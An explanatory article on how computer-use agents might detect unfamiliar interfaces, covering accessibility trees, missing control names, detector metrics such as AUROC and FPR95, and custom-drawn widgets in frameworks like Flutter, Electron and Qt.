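# Detecting unfamiliar interfaces from screenshots and accessibility data

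## What makes an interface unfamiliar to an agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. It observes the software through screenshots, the accessibility tree (the structured list of on-screen elements that programs expose to screen readers), or both. The model that chooses its actions was trained on large collections of images and text, including images of software. When the agent opens a program unlike anything in those collections, the model still chooses an action, and a click on the wrong control can send a message or erase a file.

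A cautious agent would notice that an interface is unfamiliar before acting on it. Signs might include controls without names, widgets that the application draws itself, unknown icons, odd layouts, or unusual values in the model's internal representations. An unfamiliarity signal is any number or flag that is computed before an action and meant to rise when an interface is unfamiliar.

A hypothetical small firm keeps its old records in an archive program that a local contractor wrote. The toolbar has three icons and no words. A box with an arrow pointing in moves the selected records to storage, a box with an arrow pointing out brings them back, and a box with a diagonal stroke across it permanently deletes them without confirmation. A user asks the agent to put last year's invoices into storage. The agent has to pick an icon, but to the agent, the arrow pointing in could mean "import" and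 the stroke could mean "seal the box".

### The loop, and the moment for a warning

An agent observes the screen, chooses an action, has it executed, and observes again. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, represents this loop as a sequence $(o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_T)$. At step $t$ the agent receives the user's instruction and the observation $o_t$ and produces the action $a_t$, which a separate controller validates and executes. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for connecting the Claude models to a desktop, the model returns a request such as a left click at given coordinates, and the developer's own program performs the click and reports back, so the developer can add a check before the click.

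*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides a step more finely into four events: the environment changes, the observation arrives, the decision becomes final (after which nothing can alter the action), and the application receives the action. A warning has to come after the observation arrives and before the decision is final. In the archive program, that means after the screenshot with the three icons arrives and before the controller releases the click and can no longer recall it. A check that relies on the next screenshot, which shows the invoices gone, comes too late.

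The length of that interval depends on the software around the model. Google's guide to computer use with its Gemini models describes a safety decision that can accompany a proposed action and, before the action runs, class it as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. OpenAI publishes a sample program that runs an approval function before each action and repeats the check at the moment of the click, because the page may have changed since the approval.

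Batching actions can remove the chance to check a new screen before acting on it. Claude can return several actions in one response, such as a click, typing and a screenshot. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write scripts, so that a single call can combine many actions, loops and conditions. A check on that call then covers clicks on screens that did not exist when the model wrote the script. If one script opens an archive program and presses a toolbar button, the model receives no screenshot of the toolbar before the press unless the script captures one and stops.

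Warnings can also be out of date. Chen and Wang show two runs in which an agent tried to click a notification before it disappeared. Both failed, with 400 milliseconds between observation and action. In one, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to its action. In the other, it vanished before then, but the latest screenshot still showed it. Their tasks concern changing screens, not unfamiliar ones, but a slow unfamiliarity signal may likewise describe a screen that is no longer there.

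### What a screenshot and an accessibility tree contain

A screenshot shows the shapes, colours, positions and text that a program draws, but omits most of what the controls can do. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a tool layer that gives agents access to accessibility data on the Mac, uses the word "Send" as an example. The pixels show the word, but usually not whether it belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke. An accessibility tree can hold these facts. On macOS, it represents each element by its role, name, value, state, place in the hierarchy, frame on the screen and supported actions.

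A simplified tree for the archive program's toolbar might look like this. The columns give the index, role, accessible name (the text that identifies a control in the tree), state, frame (x, y, width and height) and supported action.

```
[12] toolbar    "Records"         enabled  (0, 40, 640, 36)
[13]   button   ""                enabled  (8, 42, 32, 32)     press
[14]   button   ""                enabled  (44, 42, 32, 32)    press
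[15]   button   ""                enabled  (80, 42, 32, 32)    press
[16]   textbox  "Search records"  enabled  (140, 42, 240, 32)  set value
```

The fragment shows that 13, 14 and 15 are buttons that respond to a press. It doesn't describe the drawings, so in the fragment storage and permanent deletion differ only in their horizontal position. The screenshot shows the three drawings but doesn't confirm that any of them is a button. An agent with both inputs can match them by position but still has no label for what each button does. If the contractor had named the three buttons in the code, an agent that reads the tree would have known what they do, but this wouldn't have helped an agent that works from screenshots alone.

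Besides having empty names, trees can be incomplete, noisy, stale or misleading, according to Liu and colleagues. They also list regions such as drawing canvases, remote desktops and media timelines, where an agent may have to fall back on the pixels. An empty name is not always a fault, because a decorative image needs no description. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, studied Android trees, which record each element's class and bounds, whether it responds to a tap, and any description the developer supplied. This information is not enough to tell a decorative image from a meaningful one. People also find the distinction hard. When two coders labelled 300 elements by hand, 11 of their 20 disagreements about label status were over whether an image was decorative or meaningful.

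An element's name can also be too vague to show what the element does. *SCUBA* (2025), a test of agents on Salesforce's business software, shows the element list that some of its agents receive. Three entries in the list are named "Expand", and the text alone does not show whether the middle one opens the item above it or the item below, though looking at the page probably would.

Not all agents get both screenshots and accessibility data. Google's *Accessibility for agents*, a page of advice for web developers, states that agents use the accessibility tree to find interactive elements and that missing labels can stop them from finishing a task. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots in their main experiments, because every platform can supply them while tree data may be incomplete or absent. Problems in the tree, such as missing labels, don't affect an agent that uses only screenshots,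 although a separate monitor could still read the tree and raise an alarm on the agent's behalf.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

**The interface is new to the model.** The archive program almost certainly is, since one contractor wrote it for one customer. Newness comes in degrees. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), on agents that adapt to unfamiliar applications, describes earlier work that separates unseen task instances (roughly, a known task with new details), unseen task templates (a new kind of task) and unseen apps. An update can make even a popular program partly new. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 tasks across old and new versions of 20 popular apps, and only 44% kept the same sequence of steps. The rest had added or missing steps, moved entry points, renamed controls or new detours. Three fine-tuned models that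 received correct step sequences from the old versions did noticeably worse on the new ones.

A new interface does not necessarily confuse an agent. Shen and colleagues built 18 applications for their benchmark, including a shop, a bank and a food-delivery service, so the models they tested had probably never encountered them. But the shopping cart in a new shop can still look and work like the carts in other shops.

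**The accessibility data describe the interface poorly.** This is a property of the software and is the same for every model. Even a well-known program can have a button without a name, and an agent that recognises the icon will still press it correctly. In Rico, a collection of Android screens from 2017, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that highly rated apps had no better descriptions of their elements than poorly rated ones. Missing names are common even in the newer collection they examined, so missing names alone do not show that a screen is unfamiliar.

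**The controls are ambiguous to anyone.** A new employee at the firm would hesitate over the three icons too. In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a task that is ambiguous by design. Ten identical-looking items hide ten different messages, the instruction names one of the messages, and an item shows its message only when the cursor moves onto it. No training would let a model know which item to try first. A probe helps, meaning an action taken to learn what a control does before committing to its use. Here the uncertainty is easy to see, and hovering is enough to resolve it. Four of the five general-purpose models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, solved all 150 cases.

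**The interface looks familiar but behaves differently.** The agent has no visible reason to hesitate. Lu and colleagues paired an ordinary dragging task, in which the object follows the cursor one to one, with a variant in which the pointer stays at the centre and the view moves. In the variant, the object moves by the cursor's displacement times a factor that varies between cases and isn't shown in the first image. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the ordinary cases and 2.0% of the altered ones. Some altered cases also began with the target off the screen, so part of the gap may be due to the model's limited initial view rather than the hidden factor.

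The paper also states the difficulty formally, in a way that sets a limit for every detector. Let $z$ be the hidden property and $D(z)$ everything the agent has observed so far. Two settings $z_1 \neq z_2$ can give $D(z_1) = D(z_2)$ but require different next actions. Any unfamiliarity signal $f$ that uses only those observations must then return $f(D(z_1)) = f(D(z_2))$, so it flags both cases or neither. Suppose the contractor updates the archive program so that the storage icon also wipes the local copy of each record. The toolbar and its accessibility tree stay identical, so only a harmless trial or outside knowledge, such as the release notes, could reveal the change.

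Each condition can occur alone, as the invented cases below illustrate. The last column gives the result of one simple signal, a check for controls without accessible names.

| Condition | A case in which it occurs alone | Check for missing names |
|---|---|---|
| New to the model | A parish's own register program, with large text buttons that the tree names in full and that do what their labels promise | No flag |
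| Poorly described | A famous media player whose triangular play button has no accessible name | Flag |
| Ambiguous to anyone | A common web form with two buttons that both read "Continue", on the screen and in the tree | No flag |
| Familiar look, different behaviour | A well-known mail program in which an administrator has set the "Archive" button to delete | No flag |

The archive program in its original form combines newness, missing names and ambiguity, so the check would catch it. The check would also interrupt the agent at the media player, where it needs no help, and fail to warn it at the mail program, where it does. How useful the check is in practice depends on how often these conditions occur together in real software.

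### Unfamiliar relative to what?

Whether an interface is unfamiliar depends on the model as much as on the software. Researchers call a screen in-distribution if it resembles a stated set of reference data, usually the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs markedly from that set. The same screen can be OOD for one model but not for another.

Terms such as "out-of-distribution" are clearest when a paper names the reference set. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) trained its model on AndroidControl and AITZ, two collections of recorded phone tasks, and tested it on 160 episodes (1,598 steps) from a third collection, GUI-Odyssey, whose tasks are longer and cross between apps. No GUI-Odyssey episode was used in training or tuning. In this paper, "out-of-distribution" means different from AndroidControl and AITZ, partly in the length and structure of the tasks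 and not only in how the screens look.

Even when a model's training set is named, the model may have learned from other data first. Han and colleagues, for example, fine-tune Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model that may already have learned from screens in its earlier training data. They describe operational knowledge about particular apps as scarce in such data, but that description applies to apps on average, and a particular app may still be well covered. Commercial models are harder to assess because outside researchers and users usually cannot look up whether a given program was in the training data. The measurements by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cover two public research collections, so they don't show what closed models learned from.

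The remaining options are to guess from circumstances or to use a substitute reference set. A program finished last month cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year, while one that has been on sale for a decade probably was, in some version. An operator can also collect screens the agent has handled well and measure how far a new screen is from them, for example in the model's internal representations. This distance can differ from the distance to the training data, because the collected screens reflect only the agent's record at one firm.

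### Measuring a detector on ten screens

Suppose someone has sorted ten screens into five familiar and five unfamiliar ones, and a detector gives each one a score that should be higher for unfamiliar screens.

| Screens | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.35, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC here is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar screen above a random familiar one. Five unfamiliar and five familiar screens make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar screen at 0.35 scores higher than three familiar ones, those at 0.60, 0.75 and 0.80 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.90 scores higher than all five. The detector therefore ranks 20 of the 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.80. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

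An agent needs a threshold, though, and AUROC does not provide one. FPR95 is the share of negative cases that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of positive cases. With five unfamiliar screens as the positive cases, the detector must accept all five, because four would be only 80%. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.35, which causes false alarms on the familiar screens at 0.40 and 0.85. These are two of the five familiar screens, so FPR95 is 40%.

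Some papers treat the familiar screens as the positive class instead. The detector must then accept all five familiar screens, including the one that scored 0.85, and at that threshold it also accepts four of the five unfamiliar screens. FPR95 becomes 80% on the same ten scores, while AUROC stays at 0.80. Two published FPR95 values are comparable only if both papers use the same positive class.

Suppose the archive toolbar is the unfamiliar screen that scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 catches the other four unfamiliar screens with one false alarm, but it misses the toolbar, so the agent clicks in the archive program without pausing. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the toolbar, but the number of false alarms for each unfamiliar screen caught depends on how rare such screens are, which neither metric reflects. If 10 screens in 1,000 are unfamiliar and the rates from the example hold,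 the detector flags all 10, along with 396 familiar screens.

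## What does a missing accessible name tell an agent?

A missing accessible name is the easiest signal of unfamiliarity to compute, because checking for it requires only the accessibility tree, with no model or training data. In the archive program, this check would flag all three icons. How strongly a flag indicates unfamiliarity depends on where names come from and how many ordinary controls lack one.

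### Where a control's name comes from

Visible text usually serves as a button's name, so a screen reader announces a "Save" button by the word on it. A button that shows only a picture needs a name from the developer. On Android, the developer supplies it in an attribute called the content description, which never appears on the screen. *Unblind Your Apps* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a button that adds a playlist. The developer stores the words "add playlist" in the app's text file and refers to them in the button's code. When a blind user moves to the button, Android's screen reader, TalkBack, reads the words aloud.

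A text field can also take its name from a hint, such as "Enter your email", which disappears when the user types, or from a separate label that the developer links to it. A screen reader can also announce text nested inside a control as its name. On the web, a form field can take its name from a `<label>` element or from an `aria-label`, `aria-labelledby` or `title` attribute. An image takes its name from its alternative text.

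A check that reads only one of these sources will report some names as missing when they aren't. For example, a row in a settings menu may respond to a tap and have no text or description of its own, but contain a separate text element reading "Bluetooth". A screen reader can announce the row as "Bluetooth", but a check that looks only at the row's own fields would flag it as unnamed.

### Testing for a missing name

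Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wrote a rule that software can apply to millions of Android elements. It first discards elements that are not marked visible or have no area. It then assigns each remaining element a role from its class name: input, button, image, web, text, container or other. Finally, it cleans the element's visible text $t(e)$ and content description $d(e)$ by removing blank space and the filler strings "none", "null" and "nan". An element $e$ needs a description when

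$$\text{needs}(e) = \neg\,\text{exempt}(e) \land t(e) = \varnothing \land (\text{image}(e) \lor \text{interactive}(e)).$$

An element needs a description if it is not exempt, shows no text, and is either an image or something the user can operate. Containers are exempt because they only group other elements. Web views, which embed a web page in an app, are exempt because their contents don't appear in the tree. Disabled controls still count, since a screen reader announces them too. If an element needs a description and $d(e)$ is empty, the rule marks it as unlabelled. Coverage is the share of elements needing a description that have one.

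If the archive program were an Android app, the toolbar would be exempt as a container, but the three icons would need descriptions, which they lack. If "Search records" were only a hint inside the search box, the rule would also mark the box as unlabelled, and coverage would be 0 of 4. Counting hints as names would raise it to 1 of 4.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich each coded the same 300 elements by hand, without seeing the other's answers or the rule's, and then compared their answers with the rule's output. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two coders agree completely. Between the two of them, kappa was 0.96 for an element's role and 0.91 for whether it was labelled. On labelling, the rule's agreement with each of them was slightly higher, at 0.96 and 0.95. The rule is therefore a fair substitute for a person working from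 the same data. However, it can't tell which images are decorative, so it counts every image without text as needing a description, which makes its coverage figures lower bounds.

A further test checks for placeholders, which fill the field without explaining the control. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count a description as a placeholder if it names the type of widget ("button"), repeats the element's identifier in the code, or consists of a single character or a bare number.

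### How often names are missing

The two researchers applied the rule to two collections of Android screens used to train and test agents. Rico contains 66,261 screens from a 2017 crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, contains recordings of people carrying out instructions on a phone. The researchers used half of its files, which contain 7,623 recorded tasks and 49,822 screens. The table shows what share of the elements that needed a description had one.

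| Elements that need a description | Rico | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |

The second row covers "icon-like" elements, the paper's term for images and buttons that respond to a tap and show no text. Decorative images are hardly a problem here, because an image that does something when tapped needs a name. More than a third of these elements in AndroidControl still had no description.

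Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes and switches, had the lowest name coverage in both collections. Counting hints as names raises coverage of AndroidControl's inputs only to 30.99%, and Rico did not record hints.

The gap of 39.5 percentage points between the two columns does not depend on one coding decision, since it stayed between 29.6 and 40.2 points under all five versions of the rule that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried. But it may not reflect seven years of progress, because the collections also differ in how their makers chose the apps, how they captured the screens and which Android versions they used. AndroidControl covers 833 apps selected for demonstrating tasks, which are probably better maintained than the apps in a broad crawl.

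An older study by Chen and colleagues supports this caution. They crawled Google Play at random and found 10,408 apps with image-based buttons. Of the 820,962 such buttons, 66.54% had no description, and 77.38% of the apps had at least one undescribed button. In Rico, 66.8% of tappable graphics had no description. This broad sample, published three years after Rico's crawl, was therefore similar to Rico, so some of AndroidControl's advantage may come from its choice of apps.

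The accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) scans the home pages of the top million websites each year with an automatic checker. The average rose from 51 detected errors per page in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026). In 2025, 29.6 of the 51 were text with too little contrast. Most of the errors therefore have nothing to do with names, so the figures for particular problems are more useful. The 2026 figures come from Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, a web agency's summary of the scan. QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026) gives the same values for form fields and images. The 2019 column comes from WebAIM's first scan (2019).

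| Home pages with at least one | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image without alternative text | 68% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form field without a label | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51% |
| Empty link | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Empty button | 25% | 29.6% | 30.6% |

Home pages averaged 6.3 form fields in 2025, and 34.2% of those fields had no proper label. An agent spends much of its time deeper in a site, on checkout forms and account settings, which may have many more fields.

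### How often an alarm would sound

AndroidControl's totals give a base rate for the simplest alarm, which goes off whenever any element on the screen lacks a name it needs. Across 49,822 screens, 1,462,544 elements needed a description and 837,536 had one.

$$\frac{1{,}462{,}544}{49{,}822} \approx 29.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}462{,}544 - 837{,}536}{49{,}822} \approx 12.5$$

The average screen therefore had about 29 elements that needed a description, of which about 12.5 lacked one. Missing descriptions were widespread rather than confined to a few screens. In half of the recorded tasks, fewer than 50.6% of the elements that needed a description had one. An agent that paused whenever a name was missing would pause almost all the time in apps like these and get little done.

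Counting the missing names doesn't make the alarm reliable. The same calculation for Rico gives about 6.2 missing names per screen, half as many as in AndroidControl, even though Rico's coverage is far worse, because Rico's screens had fewer elements that needed a description. A threshold such as "more than ten unnamed elements" would partly measure how crowded the screen is.

Restricting the alarm to image-based buttons helps, but not enough. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 60.79% of screens with such buttons had at least one without a description. On the web, an alarm for empty buttons would go off on 30.6% of home pages, which is more tolerable but still frequent for an agent that visits dozens of pages a day.

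A better rule checks only the control the agent is about to click. The agent proposes coordinates, so the software must first find the matching element in the tree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for the clicks in AndroidControl. They took the most deeply nested element under the point and, if it didn't respond to taps, moved up to the nearest enclosing element that did. This found an element for 99.92% of clicks. They had to move up the tree for 43.71% of them, so a checker that skipped this step would often examine the wrong element.

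They then compared the elements people touched with the other elements on the same screens. The table converts their coverage figures to show how many elements lacked a description.

| Elements that need a description | Touched, without one | Others on the same screens, without one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.9% | 43.1% |
| Clickable only | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 30.0% | 39.0% |

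If the agent chose the same targets as the people in the recordings, an alarm restricted to tappable graphics would sound on 30% of its clicks on them. Controls with visible text would never trigger the alarm, so the rate over all clicks would be lower. But if a task involves clicking three tappable graphics, and each has an independent 30% chance of lacking an accessible name, the alarm would sound at least once in about 66% of such tasks.

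The first row shows the opposite pattern mostly because of which screens the tasks visited. The choice of element within a screen accounts for only about 0.8 of its 2.7 points, which could be chance. The row also compares different kinds of elements, since most of the touched ones respond to a tap and most of the others are images that don't. The last row compares icons with other icons, and touched icons had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often than untouched ones. About 5.5 of those points are because people's touches fell more often on screens with well-described icons, and about 3.5 are because people touched the better-described icons on a given screen. Content descriptions aren't visible on the screen, so people were probably not choosing by them. Perhaps people tap icons for the most common functions, such as search and back, more often, and developers also take more care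 with them.

This matters for anyone who uses recorded demonstrations to set an alarm threshold. If an agent in everyday use must press the icons that the demonstrators passed over, the alarm will sound on 39% of them rather than 30%. Success rates on benchmarks built from demonstrations could be too high for the same reason, but only if the agent's real targets resemble the untouched icons, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not test.

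### Developer neglect or a new interface?

Missing names are common, but they could still help an agent detect unfamiliar interfaces if they were more common on those interfaces. AndroidControl allows a rough test because it groups its test tasks by what the training tasks covered. On tasks similar to those in training, 55.17% of the elements needing a description had one, compared with 54.78% on tasks in apps that the training set did not contain.

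A missing description can serve as a detector that scores an element 1 if it has no description and 0 if it has one. It flags 45.22% of the elements in unseen apps and 44.83% of those in the familiar condition. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is $0.5 + (0.4522 - 0.4483)/2 \approx 0.502$, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring whole screens might work a little better, but the averages are so close that a large improvement seems unlikely. The groups of test tasks overlap, and "unseen" means absent from AndroidControl's training tasks, so a commercial model's training data may still include some of these apps.

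Popularity is another rough proxy for familiarity, since a model has probably encountered more pictures and descriptions of apps that millions of people use. Chen and colleagues compared the number of installations with the share of image-based buttons lacking a description and found almost no rank correlation (0.046). The type of app made more difference. In games, photography and personalisation, over 70% of apps left more than 80% of such buttons undescribed, while about 40% of finance, business, transport and productivity apps left fewer than 20% undescribed. An agent that paused at every unnamed button would therefore tend to pause more often in a famous game than in an obscure accounting program, even though the game is probably more familiar to it.

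Developers' reports about their own work are consistent with this. Indika, Kazman and Peruma (2026), in *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility*, surveyed 110 mobile developers in 43 countries. Only 46 had added alternative text for images to their apps. Developers described projects with no time for accessibility and employers with little interest in it. Testing mostly came during or after development, and nine respondents considered accessibility from the start. Ten had never added accessibility features to a mobile app, and four of them said nobody had required it. These reasons are unrelated to how unusual the interface is.

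The best argument for the other side comes from the same survey. In seventeen responses, developers blamed their programming tools, including cross-platform frameworks, which often have weak accessibility support. In such cases, a missing name may result from an unusual framework. One developer who had added no accessibility features explained that the apps were not popular and had never got beyond a first basic version.

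That last description would fit the archive program. A contractor who writes software for one customer has no app-store reviewers and perhaps no blind users, and the resulting software is both badly labelled and new to every model. The studies of Android apps cover public apps, so their near-zero correlations don't rule out a stronger link in private business software. Testing for one would require measuring label coverage inside companies. Until then, an unnamed control alone is poor evidence that an interface is new to the agent.

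### What the agent loses without the name

Even in a well-known app, an agent that reads the accessibility tree loses information when a name is missing. If the tree is its only input, an unnamed target is a good reason to stop, as with the archive program's identical toolbar entries. An agent that also receives the screenshot loses less, because it can sometimes infer the target's meaning from the image.

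The results in *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) can be mistaken for a measurement of the loss from missing accessible names. The study recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, then gave the same tasks to agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, completed 78.3% of the tasks with a mouse, a keyboard and the full screen. It completed 41.67% with the keyboard alone, which was meant to imitate the use of a screen reader, and 28.3% with a magnified view that showed only part of the screen. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, went from 20% to zero in both restricted conditions.

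The drop from 78.3% to 41.67% measures the effect of restricting the agent to a keyboard, not the effect of missing names. The agent still saw the whole screen. A screen reader was running, but the agent received neither its speech nor the accessibility tree. The controls' names, or lack of them, were the same in both conditions, and the agent couldn't read them in either. With only a keyboard, it had to reach each control through a series of key presses instead of clicking it. Its average time per task doubled, from 325 to 651 seconds, and it often lost track of which window would receive the next keystroke.

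The recordings of people show more about working from names. Blind and low-vision participants succeeded in about 85% of the tasks, compared with 99% for sighted participants, and took more than twice as long. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, checked which window was active, and often repeated an action to confirm its result. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that these habits slowed them down but reduced premature and wrong actions.

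Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no clear effect of missing descriptions on the length of the AndroidControl demonstrations when they used only the first screen inside the app, which is fixed before the person does anything. In their first analysis, the expected number of steps fell by 18% as the share of described elements on a task's screens rose from none to all. But that analysis also adjusted for the total number of elements on all the screens visited, which grows with every step. With only the first screen, the estimated fall was 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.5% to a rise of 8.6%. The people in these recordings could presumably see the icons, so invisible descriptions were unlikely to have helped them much. The result might be very different for an agent that reads only the tree.

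Running an agent on the same tasks twice, with and without names in the accessibility tree, would directly test whether it depends on them. It would take less work to report the agent's success separately for targets with and without descriptions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend to benchmark designers. An agent that succeeds only on described targets can have a similar overall score to one that succeeds on both kinds, but a missing name would be a useful warning of failure only for the first.

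### Names that are present but wrong

The check for missing names does not flag a control that has a useless name. In Rico, 10.25% of the descriptions were placeholders by the test described earlier, compared with 1.95% in AndroidControl. If the alarm also treated placeholders as missing, it would raise only about one more flag for every three AndroidControl screens, and coverage there would fall from 57.27% to 56.15%. In its 2025 web scan, WebAIM judged 13.4% of alternative texts to be questionable or repetitive, such as "image", a file name, or a copy of the text next to the picture.

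Vague names are harder to catch. Chen and colleagues suspect that many developers would call the playlist button "add", which is correct but doesn't tell the listener what it adds. A word list can't reliably pick out such names, because "add" may be perfectly clear in a program that has only one thing to add. WebAIM found links with text such as "click here" or "more" on 13.7% of home pages in 2025. The surrounding text often explains these links, so an agent that reads the whole page has context that a checker reading one name at a time lacks.

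A name can also be fluent and specific but false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that the keyword test would miss such names, so their figures for placeholders are a minimum for bad names of all kinds. Software can detect some false names by comparing them with the visible text. On the web, an `aria-label` replaces a button's visible text in the accessibility tree, so a button that shows "Delete" can have the accessible name "Close", and software can flag the conflict. This check doesn't work for a button with only an icon, because it has no visible text to compare.

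Suppose the contractor names the archive program's buttons, but copies the first button's code to make the third and forgets to change the name. The tree now lists two buttons called "Move to storage", one of which permanently deletes records. The check for missing names, which used to flag all three buttons, now flags none. A check for duplicate names would catch this mistake, but neither check would catch it if the contractor had swapped the names of the storage and delete buttons. An agent that relied on the tree would then delete last year's invoices when trying to move them to storage.

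## How do custom-drawn widgets and unseen frameworks show themselves?

Suppose the contractor had painted the archive program's toolbar icons instead of building them from standard buttons. The window could look exactly the same, but the toolbar's part of the accessibility tree might contain only this:

```
[12] group      ""                enabled  (0, 40, 136, 36)
[13] textbox    "Search records"  enabled  (140, 42, 240, 32)  set value
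```

The three icons are now custom-drawn widgets, meaning controls that an application draws on its own instead of using the platform's standard components. They have no entries in the accessibility tree, so a check for missing names doesn't flag them. An agent has to compare the tree with the screen to notice them.

### Why standard controls appear in the tree

Every operating system has an accessibility interface through which programs describe their controls to other software. Shen and colleagues list UI Automation and the older Microsoft Active Accessibility on Windows, the AX protocol on macOS, and AT-SPI on the GNOME desktop for Linux. An application framework is the toolkit a developer uses to build a user interface, and it normally connects the program to the accessibility interface. When a developer adds a standard button labelled "Save", the framework supplies the code that draws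 it, responds to clicks, and reports its role, name, state and position.

A developer who paints a button gets none of this automatically. The program draws a rectangle and the word "Save", then tests whether each click falls inside the rectangle. The operating system receives only an area of pixels. To put the button in the accessibility tree, the developer must create a separate accessible element and keep its name, position and state consistent with the drawing. *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021) points out that even UIKit, Apple's own toolkit for the iPhone, leaves this work to developers who make custom views.

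A browser builds a web page's accessibility tree automatically from the DOM, its internal record of the page's elements, and standard elements such as `<button>` produce accurate entries, according to *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026). An HTML canvas is a single DOM element that a script paints on. Buttons painted there are not elements, so they don't appear in the tree unless the developer adds ordinary HTML to represent them.

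### What each framework exposes by default

Flutter, Google's toolkit for building one app for several platforms, draws its whole web interface on a single canvas. It also keeps a description of its widgets that it can translate into HTML for screen readers. According to Flutter's official guide, *Web accessibility*, this translation is off by default for performance reasons. A user turns it on by pressing an invisible button labelled "Enable accessibility". Developers can also turn it on in code, and a change to Flutter's source code lets automated tests do so through a parameter in the web address. Even then, developers must describe custom components themselves, although standard widgets such as tab bars receive roles automatically, according to skills.sh's *flutter-accessibility-audit*, a republished set of instructions for coding agents.

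The invisible button is an unusually clear sign of Flutter. In the HTML that Flutter published, it is an element named `flt-semantics-placeholder`, one pixel wide and one pixel high, just outside the top left corner of the page. A screenshot doesn't show it and a mouse can't reach it, but an agent that reads the page's elements can recognise it and activate it to get a much fuller accessibility tree.

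Accessibility support in Electron and Java applications often has to be turned on. Electron packages a web application with a copy of the Chromium browser, which normally builds its full accessibility tree only after it detects a screen reader or similar software. Swing, a Java toolkit, draws its own controls but provides accessibility descriptions for the standard ones. On Windows, other programs read these descriptions through the Java Access Bridge, which users usually have to enable. Linux can need a similar step, and *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent interface that turns on the desktop's accessibility connection automatically.

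An Electron program can expose a lot of data when accessibility is on. Wang and colleagues captured one window of Obsidian, a note-taking program built with Electron, and the raw accessibility data came to 30,526 tokens (the units of text a model reads). Their compact version used 1,237 tokens and still gave the agent 48 elements it could refer to.

Qt, a framework for desktop programs, describes its standard widgets to the operating system. Wang and colleagues, citing Qt and Microsoft documentation, warn that custom-drawn content may have no accessible elements, that accessible objects may not match widgets one to one, and that items in a long list may be absent until the program displays them. A Qt program can therefore have a full accessibility tree for its dialogs but no elements for a custom-drawn chart in the middle of the window.

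Game engines offered the least accessibility support. In 2021, according to Zhang and colleagues, developers using Unity had to buy a plugin that imitated a screen reader or build an equivalent themselves. A game's buttons were missing from the accessibility tree by default at the time, though newer versions may offer more support.

Because of these defaults, an empty accessibility tree can mean that the developer custom-drew the whole interface or that accessibility hasn't been switched on. An agent should try switching it on first, since this may fill the tree without affecting the user's data.

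### Signs in the tree

Some signs of custom drawing appear in the accessibility tree, while others take a screenshot or an action to detect. All of them also have more ordinary explanations.

| Trace | Likely source | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A large container without useful children | A canvas, timeline or drawing area | Accessibility is off, or the items have not loaded |
| A generic role or unknown class name | A custom component | A standard component under a company's own name |
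| Visible text that the tree lacks | Text that the program painted | Words inside a photograph, or an outdated tree |
| A listed action that does nothing | A half-finished custom control | An effect that the tree does not report |

Class names are the easiest sign to examine. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's Android rule recognises a company's own version of a standard button if its class name ends in the usual way, and counts names that match no pattern as "other". In AndroidControl, only 38.9% of the "other" elements that needed a description had one, far below the share for buttons. The "other" category includes plain generic controls as well as custom ones, so this figure doesn't describe custom controls alone.

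Generic roles can also come from the software between the application and the agent. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common tree format for all platforms. If a platform's role has no equivalent in the format, the design substitutes a generic role and adds a hint about the original. An agent that treated every generic role as suspicious would therefore flag some that only reflect gaps in the translation. The paper does not measure how often this would happen.

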